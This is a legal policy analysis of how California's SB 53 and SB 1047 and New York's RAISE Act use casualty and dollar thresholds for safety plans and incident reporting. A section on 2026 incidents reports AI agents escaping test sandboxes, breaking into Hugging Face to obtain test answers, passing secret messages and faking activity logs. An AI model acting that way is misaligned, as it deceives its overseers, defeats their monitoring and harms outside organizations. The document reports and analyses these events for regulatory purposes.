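Nobody can directly measure whether a model will contribute to fifty-one casualties, so a developer has to translate the law's severity threshold into a capability it can test for, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer treats a model that reaches this capability threshold as possibly posing a catastrophic risk. The statute gives a number only for the harm and leaves the developer to choose the capability threshold, the tests and the safeguards.

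*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the capability thresholds that three leading companies had published in their general safety policies. The table paraphrases its findings as of July 2026.

| Company | Biological weapons (Anthropic's thresholds also cover chemical weapons) | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Upper: significant help for more capable teams to do damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | None since February 2026 |
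| Google DeepMind | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human help | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities. Critical: doing this against many hardened systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |

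None of these thresholds specifies a number of casualties, so the fifty-person figure affects them only if a company uses the statute to interpret words such as "catastrophic" and "severe". Even then the effect may be slight. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic considered its own lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons too vague to judge with confidence whether a model had passed it. A company in that position would be unlikely to reach a different answer if the legislature changed fifty to a hundred.

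The table also shows that Anthropic's general policy had no cyber threshold, although SB 53's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This does not establish a breach, because the act allows a company to address the statutory risks in a framework separate from its general safety policy.

The fifty-person figure matters more when a company's own severity threshold is much higher than the law's. Commentators usually quote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as reserving the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a developer used that threshold to decide what its SB 53 framework covers, it would leave out an attack that killed three hundred people, and the attorney general could argue that the framework did not comply. The developer might reply that a model able to help kill three hundred people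 with a pathogen could probably help kill three thousand, so a single capability threshold would catch both. That argument is fairly convincing for biological weapons but much less so for cyberattacks. A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage may require far less skill than one that does $200 billion, so a capability threshold designed for the larger attack could miss the smaller one.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has left its severity level open. In 2025 it published a safety case, a structured argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the argument never defined severe harm. The company had written in related work that society should decide which harms were severe. The reviewers replied that,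 without a consensus in society, the company had to state what scale of harm it meant so that outsiders could check the argument. Their own definition was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

A planning law has good reason to contain a number, even one that nobody can apply precisely. Legislatures are one way a society decides how much harm companies should plan for, and SB 53 gives companies and their reviewers a common figure. Without one, one company might plan for fifty casualties and another for five thousand, and a reader comparing their assurances would be misled unless both disclosed the difference. A figure of a hundred would have served this purpose about as well as fifty.

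### From the legal figure to a measurable threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried to connect the legal figures with tests that an outside auditor could run. They started from expected harm, the average loss after allowing for the chance that an attack fails. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and by the average harm of a successful attack:

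expected annual harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They made this calculation for attacks with and without AI assistance, took the difference, and added up the differences for all the kinds of attack. They then adjusted the total for how widely the developer made the model available, using a value of one for access through a public API and a lower value for more restricted access.

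The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Under its central assumptions, public access to a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, the dollar half of SB 53's threshold, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under public access. For a threshold of $500 million, the limit would be about 0.74 percent.

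Halving the threshold therefore halves the exposure the calculation allows. But the $500 billion estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Since the added harm rises in proportion to that estimate, the exposure limit for a $1 billion threshold could be anywhere from about 7.4 percent to 0.74 percent. That tenfold range reflects only one of the uncertain inputs, and it is much wider than the twofold difference between the dollar figures in SB 1047 and SB 53. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves, including the values for restricted access, and present the results as illustrations. Their finding that public access would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year holds across the whole range.

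Even that finding does not mean that the model poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53, as they acknowledge. Their total covers a whole year, and about 73 percent of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, whereas the statute counts the damage from a single incident. Ten thousand frauds that each cost $100,000 add up to $1 billion, and a one in a hundred chance of a $100 billion attack on a power grid has the same expected harm, but only the grid attack could exceed the statutory threshold. To apply SB 53's definition, an auditor would need the probability that one incident does more than $1 billion of damage, which cannot be calculated from average annual harm.

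For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figure. The lower confidence limit on the model's success rate must be above zero, and with the method they specify, one success in the agreed number of trials is enough. No model had completed the whole attack before 2026. That April, GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, and a later evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded six of ten. They argue that this change in ability would justify the threshold even if their estimates of harm were wrong.

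For biological weapons, they planned to use the casualty half of SB 53's definition. They divided an attack into stages, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it and avoiding detection, and set out how to combine the chances of success at each stage. But they found too little evidence to quantify the result, and they did not estimate how often people would attempt such attacks or how many casualties each would cause. Their work therefore provides no estimate to compare with the fifty-person figure. This gap is tolerable for a planning duty, because a company can still explain which capabilities worry it and why, but it would be a bigger problem for a court that had to decide whether a release was lawful.

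Anterola and colleagues also note that SB 53 could not enforce a common capability threshold, because it penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, not for missing an industry-wide standard. If regulators later adopted such a standard, the choice of test and required score would probably affect companies more than the choice between fifty and a hundred casualties.

### From one hundred to fifty

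SB 53's casualty figure was originally higher. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a bill that defined catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. As amended on 5 September, the bill put the figure at fifty people.

Legislators made the bill lighter in most other ways at the same time. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. This seems to support the claim under test, since the casualty figure fell as the consequences became milder.

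The July bill, however, was already a law about plans and disclosure. It contained no ban on dangerous releases, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "light-touch approach" when the figure was still a hundred. The amendments made the duties easier to meet but did not change what kind of duties they were. If legislators had thought that a planning duty justified a figure of fifty, they could have used that figure from the start.

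They also narrowed other parts of the definition. In July it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September only a single incident counted. Suppose a model carried out a campaign of ten attacks that each seriously injured fifteen people. The July definition would have covered the campaign, since it caused 150 casualties, but the September definition would not, unless a court treated the campaign as one incident. A single attack that injured seventy people, however, would fall short of the July figure but exceed the September one. The July draft also covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack, whereas the final act covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades someone's control. So it is unclear whether the definition as a whole became broader or narrower.

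In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection left the lower casualty figure out of its list of the main amendments and gave no reason for the change. It explained the definition as a whole by referring to the governor's expert working group, which had recommended concentrating on risks that go beyond those of earlier technologies. That recommendation helps explain why the act singles out weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, but not why the figure is fifty. The committee's quotations from the industry groups' objections and Anthropic's letter of support do not mention the figure either. Perhaps the lower number was a concession to the bill's supporters, who were losing the audits and the larger penalties, but this is a guess.

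The dollar figures fit poorly with the claim. SB 53 has lighter duties than SB 1047, but its dollar figure is twice as high, though the comparison is imperfect because SB 53 counts only property damage. The casualty figure fell from 100 in the July bill to 50 in the final act while the dollar figure stayed at $1 billion, which in effect raised the damage equated with one casualty from $10 million to $20 million. If legislators had lowered the threshold because the duties were light, they would have had the same reason to lower the dollar figure too.

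New York's history at first looks like better evidence for the claim. The act that its legislature passed in June 2025 set the figure at 100 people. According to two law-firm summaries, Willkie (2025) and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed that prohibition and lowered the figure to fifty, much as a legislature that accepted the claim would have done. They also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, to a tenth of those amounts.

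But a simpler explanation is that New York's negotiators may have copied the number fifty from California along with the rest of the definition of catastrophic risk, without ever discussing whether it suited a law with no ban on dangerous releases. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* relays a report that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless its entire text was replaced with California's law, before she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised. The New York State Senate text repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the kinds of incident and the exclusions.

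In July 2025, SB 53's figures were almost the same as those in the act New York had just passed. California then moved away from them, so copying cannot explain its choice of fifty. New York followed California some months later. Probably only California made a real decision to choose fifty, and the public analyses of its bill do not explain why.

The earlier New York act also covered more than liability and dangerous releases. *rtfb the raise act*, an online commentary, called it "centrally a transparency bill", because much of it required developers to write plans, publish them and disclose incidents. That fairly describes most of its provisions, but one provision could stop the release of a finished model, which would have mattered a great deal to the model's developer. A figure of fifty would have been harder to defend in that act than in the amended one, because it would have extended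 the prohibition to models that threatened smaller disasters. That argument holds whatever the negotiators intended, but their decisions add little evidence for it.

The amended act still prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This prohibition applies to safe and dangerous models alike, and the severity threshold has no effect on it.

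Neither state has a regular procedure devoted to reconsidering the number. California's working group advised policymakers to ensure they could update quantitative thresholds as technology and society changed. The California Legislature followed this advice for the definitions of models and developers, but the yearly review under section 22757.14 does not cover the fifty-person figure. From 2028, New York's new oversight office may use its annual report to recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

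The same office may also issue regulations that impose further reporting or publication requirements on developers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators accepted the figure of fifty for one set of duties, and the office could apply it to a heavier set without legislators voting on the number again.

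## Does the same figure work for reporting incidents?

SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk for both safety plans and incident reports. A plan covers harm that might happen, while a report usually covers harm that has already happened. The same threshold can therefore make a plan cover many risks but delay a report until the harm has reached that level.

### Four kinds of incident

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature listed four kinds of incident, with different thresholds.

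| Event | Harm needed before a report is due | Role of the fifty-person figure |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights | One death or bodily injury | None |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | One death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Some harm, and probably more than fifty casualties or $1 billion of property damage | Probably a minimum for reporting |
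| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None | Part of a forecast, since the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

For weight theft and loss of control, the injury need not be serious. If a model escapes its developer's control and interferes with a factory machine, which then breaks a worker's wrist, the developer must report the incident.

The fifty-person figure matters most when a model stays under control and a human misuses it. Suppose a terrorist makes a nerve agent with expert help from a model, releases the agent on a train and seriously injures thirty people. Nobody stole the weights, and the model neither escaped nor deceived its developer, so a report would be due only if a catastrophic risk had materialized. Thirty casualties may be too few for that.

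The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The developer must still send the ordinary report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

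The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it provides less early warning than it appears to. If thieves copy a model's weights and announce that they will use them to attack a hospital tomorrow, nobody has been injured yet, so on a literal reading neither deadline has started. The committee seems to have overlooked this, since its example of an incident that calls for immediate notice was "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". An unused weapon has injured no one, so the definition would probably cover it only if the model had also deceived its developer.

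### Must a developer wait for the fifty-first casualty?

A risk ordinarily materializes when the feared event happens. Since SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than fifty casualties, the attack on the train would become reportable only when the fifty-first victim died or suffered a serious injury. If thirty passengers were seriously ill on Monday and fifty-one by Friday, the 15-day reporting period would start on Friday at the earliest. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary by Arnold and Llerena (2026), reads the provision this way and calls it an "exceptionally high bar" for a report that takes little effort.

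The provision could be read more broadly, since it requires "harm" but does not repeat the number. A nerve agent on a crowded train could easily have injured hundreds, so the risk arguably materialized when the terrorist released it, and the passengers were lucky that more of them weren't hurt. The legislature also told courts to construe the act liberally, and it wanted reports to alert authorities to "ongoing and emerging risks". It would also be odd to require a report of one broken wrist after a loss of control but not of thirty poisonings.

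The stricter reading still fits the wording better. A risk of more than fifty casualties has not come true if there are only thirty, and if legislators had wanted a single injury to be enough, they could have written "death or bodily injury", as they did for weight theft and loss of control. But a cautious company would report an incident with thirty casualties anyway, because a large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report an incident it should have, while an unnecessary report does it very little harm.

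### Why a warning needs a lower trigger

Fifty casualties is a fairly low threshold for a safety plan, because the developer must consider attacks well short of a pandemic and can act on the plan before any of them happens. The same figure is high for a reporting trigger. An attack that kills or maims fifty-one people will be on the news long before the 15-day reporting deadline, and Arnold and Llerena object that such a report adds little to what the government and the public already know.

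Smaller incidents are more useful as warnings. Suppose one misuse incident in fifty causes more than fifty casualties. If incidents occur independently, an average of forty-nine smaller ones will come before the first large one. An authority that hears about every incident has many chances to notice a pattern, but if reporting is required only for incidents with more than fifty casualties, it first learns of the problem from the disaster. Nobody knows the real proportions for AI, but in most fields small accidents are much more common than large ones.

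The September 2025 amendments made early warnings less likely. They narrowed "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in its analysis among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The committee did not name the categories, but the final text suggests they are weight theft and loss of control. According to the analysis, the reporting system is meant to identify and reduce potential harms before they become catastrophes, and waiting for an injury makes that harder.

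### How triggers miss incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which incidents such rules would miss. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI rules, incident databases and fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, then reduced them to eight and arranged these as a flowchart. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the event is so dangerous that it needs attention before any harm occurs, whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, how severe the harm was and whether it was a near miss. Depending on the answers, an incident is escalated for international coordination, prompts a milder alert or is discarded.

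They took ten incidents through the flowchart to find the step at which each would have triggered a response and the evidence available at the time to support it. Then they varied the facts to see what would change the result. Five incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to neither. The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. It worked less well for harm that accumulates. At the peak of one incident, people were using the Grok chatbot to make about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. No single image was severe enough for escalation, and the incident was flagged only because the flowchart allowed assessors to group the images.

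Gomez and colleagues tested their own flowchart, not California's SB 53. They designed the criteria and also judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided some cases differently. Their criticisms of the law come from comparing its text with what they learned from the exercise, so the ten results do not measure how many incidents SB 53 would miss.

Their best criticism is that if the duty to report depends on an injury, a developer may never have the information that triggers it. For example, a company may notice that someone has copied its model's weights, but it can't watch what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organization can see both the danger and its results. International health rules already work this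 way, requiring notification after a single case of smallpox.

They also object that the fifty-person and billion-dollar figures exclude moderate harm, such as a data breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. The European Union's rules for financial firms use several lower thresholds, including disruption that affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. Firms must also add up related incidents with the same cause, whereas a catastrophic risk under SB 53 concerns a single incident.

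Gomez and colleagues use the wrong definition when they write that weight theft counts only if it results in "death, bodily injury, or property damage", citing section 1107(d)(1). SB 53 has two definitions of a critical safety incident. The one that mentions property damage is in section 1107(c)(1) of the Labor Code, and it helps determine which employees the whistleblower chapter protects. The definition for reporting, in section 22757.11(d)(1) of the Business and Professions Code, omits property damage. If thieves used stolen weights to empty bank accounts without hurting anyone, the law would protect the staff responsible for preventing such thefts, but the company would not have to report the theft. The reporting rule is therefore narrower than Gomez and colleagues thought, which strengthens their criticism of it.

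### The European Union's two definitions

The European Union's AI Act uses one concept for the dangers a developer must manage and another for the events it must report. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which covers the large-scale dangers from those models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose this risk. The events they must report are "serious incidents", which under Article 3(49) can be the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. A serious incident can also be a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

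Neither European definition sets a minimum number of casualties, as California's does, and developers may have to report a single death even if no one has decided that a systemic risk has materialized. European legislators could therefore change what developers must plan for without changing what they must report, whereas amending California's fifty-person figure would affect both.

Europe's definition also has weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues point out that it still requires harm in nearly every case, with a partial exception for fundamental rights, and that it gives developers no measurable test of when harm to health is serious.

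The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets reporting deadlines by type of event. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The five-day deadline explicitly covers the theft of model weights, so a theft can be reportable under the code even if it hasn't caused the injury that would make it reportable under California's law.

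### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment, and they escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. About 700 agents took part, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the local news site Mission Local.

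The incident was plausibly a loss of control, but it was not reportable on that ground because it injured nobody. No theft of model weights had injured anyone either, and the financial loss was far below $1 billion. The remaining ground was deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, a later investigation by the research organization METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

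California's law makes an exception for evaluations only in its clause on deception, and only for those "designed to elicit this behavior". The incident happened during a test that OpenAI designed to measure hacking, so the exception probably does not apply to agents that deceived OpenAI itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is narrower than that.

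The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. They argue that a break-in with no injuries and limited losses falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. But the clause concerns the risk of such a disaster, and hundreds of agents escaping, coordinating and falsifying records is at least some evidence that a much worse cyberattack has become more likely. Given METR's findings, one can reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, but the argument is far from conclusive.

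State officials disagreed. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its report later that month. For a September article, the office told Mission Local only that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it does not explain how the office applied the clause on deception.

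Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gotten out of their testing environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these break-ins either. Without an injury or enormous losses, the break-ins could be reportable only if the models had deceived Anthropic, not just the organizations they entered.

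There is no public evidence that either company reported these incidents to California. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say which ones. OpenAI or Anthropic could have filed a report voluntarily without the public learning of it, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

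Lowering the fifty-person figure to one would have made little difference to these cases. A loss of control already becomes reportable after one injury, and nobody was injured in these cases. A lower figure might have made the clause on deception slightly easier to meet, since a smaller disaster is easier to foresee, but the injury requirement was the bigger obstacle to reporting.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. He is probably right about the duty to report, because under that bill an incident could be reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including through a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. So SB 1047, the bill with the heavier duties, would have had the lower threshold for reporting.

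In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget, the company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This standard depends on the type of event and can be met without casualties. But the proposal as quoted concerns monitoring, and a company could monitor for such events without having to report them to the state.

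### The danger of too many reports

A low trigger also has drawbacks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the report of the governor's working group, recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms. They warned that overly broad criteria in other fields had risked "drowning signal in noise". Reviewing reports is also expensive. They cite an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably far greater. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report a developer sends. A lower trigger may not produce the reports it calls for, because compliance with mandatory reporting can be poor, as Bommasani and colleagues found for reactions to vaccines.

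The worry is strongest for common harms. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If each of those users counted as an incident, no state office could read all the reports. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies instead track how common such problems are and escalate when the rate rises abnormally.

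Reports of stolen weights and escaped models are less likely to overwhelm the state, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. If these events did become that frequent, the state would urgently need to know. The working group's advice is compatible with requiring these reports before anyone gets hurt, since a category can be tightly defined without requiring casualties, much as rules on chemical spills set a reportable quantity for each substance. Arnold and Llerena would also reduce the burden on companies by letting them send a brief notice first and a full account later, or report less urgent events periodically. They argue that a light reporting duty can cover a wider range of harms and that legislators should save narrow categories for more onerous disclosures. Their argument supports matching the threshold to the duty, and for reporting it supports a trigger well below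 fifty casualties.

Bommasani and colleagues meant the narrow criteria to be a starting point, and suggested that agencies review the reports often and have enough authority to expand the criteria. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but it does not let the office add a new kind of incident or lower a threshold, so any expansion needs new legislation. From January 2027, the office must send legislators an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Unless companies or members of the public volunteer reports of other events, legislators will learn very little from those summaries about incidents that the present triggers don't cover.

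## How did commentators confuse these functions?

Most people who argued publicly about these laws summarized the definitions in one sentence, which can easily attach a number to the wrong clause. Some of these errors are harmless, but others change what a person would be asking for if they demanded a higher or lower number.

### A minimum that SB 1047 did not contain

Soon after the legislature passed SB 1047, Vox wrote that companies that skipped the required safety measures would be liable if their system led to a "mass casualty event" or more than $500 million in damages. The article was probably *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature*. Vox was right that liability required a breach of the rules, but wrong that it required a disaster of that size, because the penalty clause also covered violations that injured one person.

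A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the discrepancy and asked whether Vox had made a mistake. A second reader, who had read the bill three or four times, replied that the minimum was in the definition of critical harm. In the second reader's view, the attorney general could sue a developer whose model had caused more than $500 million of harm, and could separately sue one that had broken the bill's transparency rules. The first reader thought the first ground should be failing to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, which a developer could do even if no critical harm occurred. The second reader objected that the developer would still have to be careless specifically about the possibility of $500 million of damage.

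The first reader was right that the bill had no liability floor. The second was also right that the duty of reasonable care concerned only critical harms, so carelessness about small risks would not have breached it.

The first reader worried that courts might reject this and hold that a person has failed to take care to avoid something only if it happens. Ordinary negligence law requires an injury before a victim can claim damages, but it treats the carelessness and the injury as separate matters, as SB 1047 did. A driver who speeds past a school is careless even if no child is hurt.

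Vox's mistake is understandable, because the bill's own author had already made it. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told two of the bill's most prominent opponents that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to test its model or reduce catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs." He wrote this on 1 July about an earlier version of the bill, but he was probably wrong about that version too. Three weeks later, Anthropic complained that the state could seek large penalties when no harm had occurred.

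The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener on 2 August that the bill created liability well beyond existing law. It pointed to the penalties of 10 and 30 percent of computing costs and to the power to order a model shut down or deleted. It also argued that existing law exposes software companies to less liability than Wiener had suggested, because their contracts with customers can bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. That is a fair point about customers, but a stranger injured in an attack has signed no contract. Wiener's comparison was also fair because anyone harmed can bring an ordinary negligence suit, whereas only the attorney general could have sued developers under this part of the bill. Neither argument depends on the $500 million figure.

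If the supposed floor had existed, a developer that feared lawsuits would have wanted the figure raised to $5 billion, and someone worried about victims would have wanted it cut to $5 million. Under the actual text, either change would mainly have changed how many dangers a developer had to guard against.

### The self-driving car

The first forum reader argued that a small accident could lead to a large penalty, using an example from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and a leading opponent of the bill. In the example, someone dies in an accident involving a self-driving car, and the company's safety protocol turns out to be much worse than its competitors' protocols. The reader thought the company might then owe damages and 10 percent of its computing costs, but was unsure whether the bill covered self-driving cars.

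The bill almost certainly would not have covered a driving model in 2024. Wiener wrote that July that no publicly released model had used enough computing for the bill to apply. A future driving model might use enough, and then whether the bill covered a crash would depend on why the car crashed.

Suppose the company skips tests that would have found a fault that could make its whole fleet run red lights at once. Such a failure could be a critical harm, because it might cause mass casualties and a person who drove that way might be guilty of a crime involving gross negligence. The fault first appears in a single car, which kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian would be an early victim of the disaster that the tests were meant to prevent. The company has broken its duty and the breach has caused a death, so the attorney general could have sought the penalty.

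Now suppose the car misreads one badly painted junction. A better protocol for preventing mass casualties would not have prevented the death, so the protocol's weakness did not cause it. The attorney general could not have sought a penalty on that ground, however poor the protocol was.

Casado's example therefore holds only if the death resulted from a breach of the bill's own duties, in which case one death could have cost a company at least $10 million. Raising the dollar threshold for damage would not have protected the company in the first version of the story, because mass casualties counted as a critical harm regardless of the amount of damage.

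### When could the attorney general act?

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, corrected several false claims by opponents, including that the bill could send developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But it also wrongly stated that the amended bill would let the attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. KQED similarly reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophic event.

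Both accounts were partly right, because the August amendments restricted the civil penalty, the remedy that developers had most reason to fear. But a lesser harm was enough for a penalty, and an injunction required no harm. Brookings concluded that the amendment significantly reduced the bill's protective power. On the correct reading, the amendment did reduce that power, but by less than Brookings concluded.

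Readers of a guide to the bill by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, had a related argument. One imagined Governor Newsom seeing an offensive AI-generated image online and telling the attorney general to shut down Grok, xAI's chatbot. Another replied that the case would fail because the bill dealt only with catastrophes, which it defined as weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties or $500 million in damages. The first reader answered that a court could stretch the phrase "other grave harms to public safety and security" to cover the image.

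The case probably would have failed, but the size of the harm was only an indirect reason. The attorney general needed a violation, and the bill did not make it a violation to let a model produce an offensive image. If the same company had neglected its safeguards against cyberattacks, the attorney general could have acted over a loss of $10,000. The critic is partly right about the phrase, since a catch-all makes a definition less certain. But those other harms had to be "of comparable severity" to the listed ones, which a single image could hardly be. A higher dollar figure would have made it slightly harder to argue that an image qualified, since it would have raised the severity required.

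The critic was partly worried about what officials would do with vague powers. Two better-known commentators, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen, had similarly warned that new regulators would look for more things to regulate. The August amendments partly addressed this worry by dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division, although a board with some influence over the rules remained. A legislature that shares this concern should limit what officials can do, because regulators who want more work can find it under any threshold.

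### Penalties for the wrong companies

In an August 2024 Fortune article, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, Brice (2024) described the bill's requirements for AI developers and then reported that the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. In the enrolled text, those amounts applied to auditors and to companies that rented out computing power. A developer's maximum started at about $10 million, so the article understated it by a factor of at least 200.

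This error distorts the comparison on which the case for a low figure rests, although it does not involve the severity threshold itself. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, and the maximum under SB 1047 was much higher. Someone who relied on the article would instead conclude that SB 1047 had the milder penalties, and that the fifty-person figure needed a stronger justification than the $500 million one.

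Two days later, Fortune (2024) described the figure's function much better. It wrote that companies would have to take reasonable care that their technology did not cause severe harm, such as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million. The article was slightly wrong to limit the damage to property, but it correctly treated the number as part of what a developer had to prevent. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also described the function accurately, explaining that a developer needed a reasonable plan to keep its model from posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of incidents costing $500 million or more.

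### Loose summaries of SB 53

In *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, an article for the news site CalMatters, Johnson wrote that SB 53 required AI companies to test whether their models could enable cybercrime or biological attacks. The statute does not generally require testing, but it does require companies to run the tests they promise, so Johnson's description may be close to how the law works in practice for companies that already test their models.

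Even so, the difference matters when arguing about the casualty threshold. If the state required a test for every plausible route to more than fifty casualties, lowering the figure to twenty-five could force companies to design and run new experiments. That would be much harder to defend than the same change under the actual law, where a company may be able to comply by writing a few more pages about tests it already runs.

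Johnson also described catastrophic risk as a model that "demonstrates the ability" to kill or injure fifty or more people. The statute covers a foreseeable and material risk, which can exist before a model has demonstrated that ability. Under Johnson's wording, a company could wait for proof before it planned. The article also made the law look broader than it is by leaving out the requirement that injuries be serious. It then understated the law's reach by saying that only companies earning $500 million or more must comply, when smaller frontier developers also have some duties.

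Other summaries changed the casualty figure itself. The California State Assembly's analysis of September 2025 referred at one point to risks that would result in "more than 50 deaths", although it gave the full definition elsewhere. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, mentioned only serious injury to more than fifty people. Leaving out death is harmless, because readers will assume that deaths count too, but leaving out serious injury makes the threshold seem much higher than it is. If an attack seriously injures four people for each one it kills, it exceeds the statutory figure with eleven deaths, because the total is then fifty-five casualties. The same kind of attack would need fifty-one deaths, and 255 casualties, to exceed a threshold of fifty deaths. Someone who thinks a threshold of fifty deaths is too high may therefore accept the real one.

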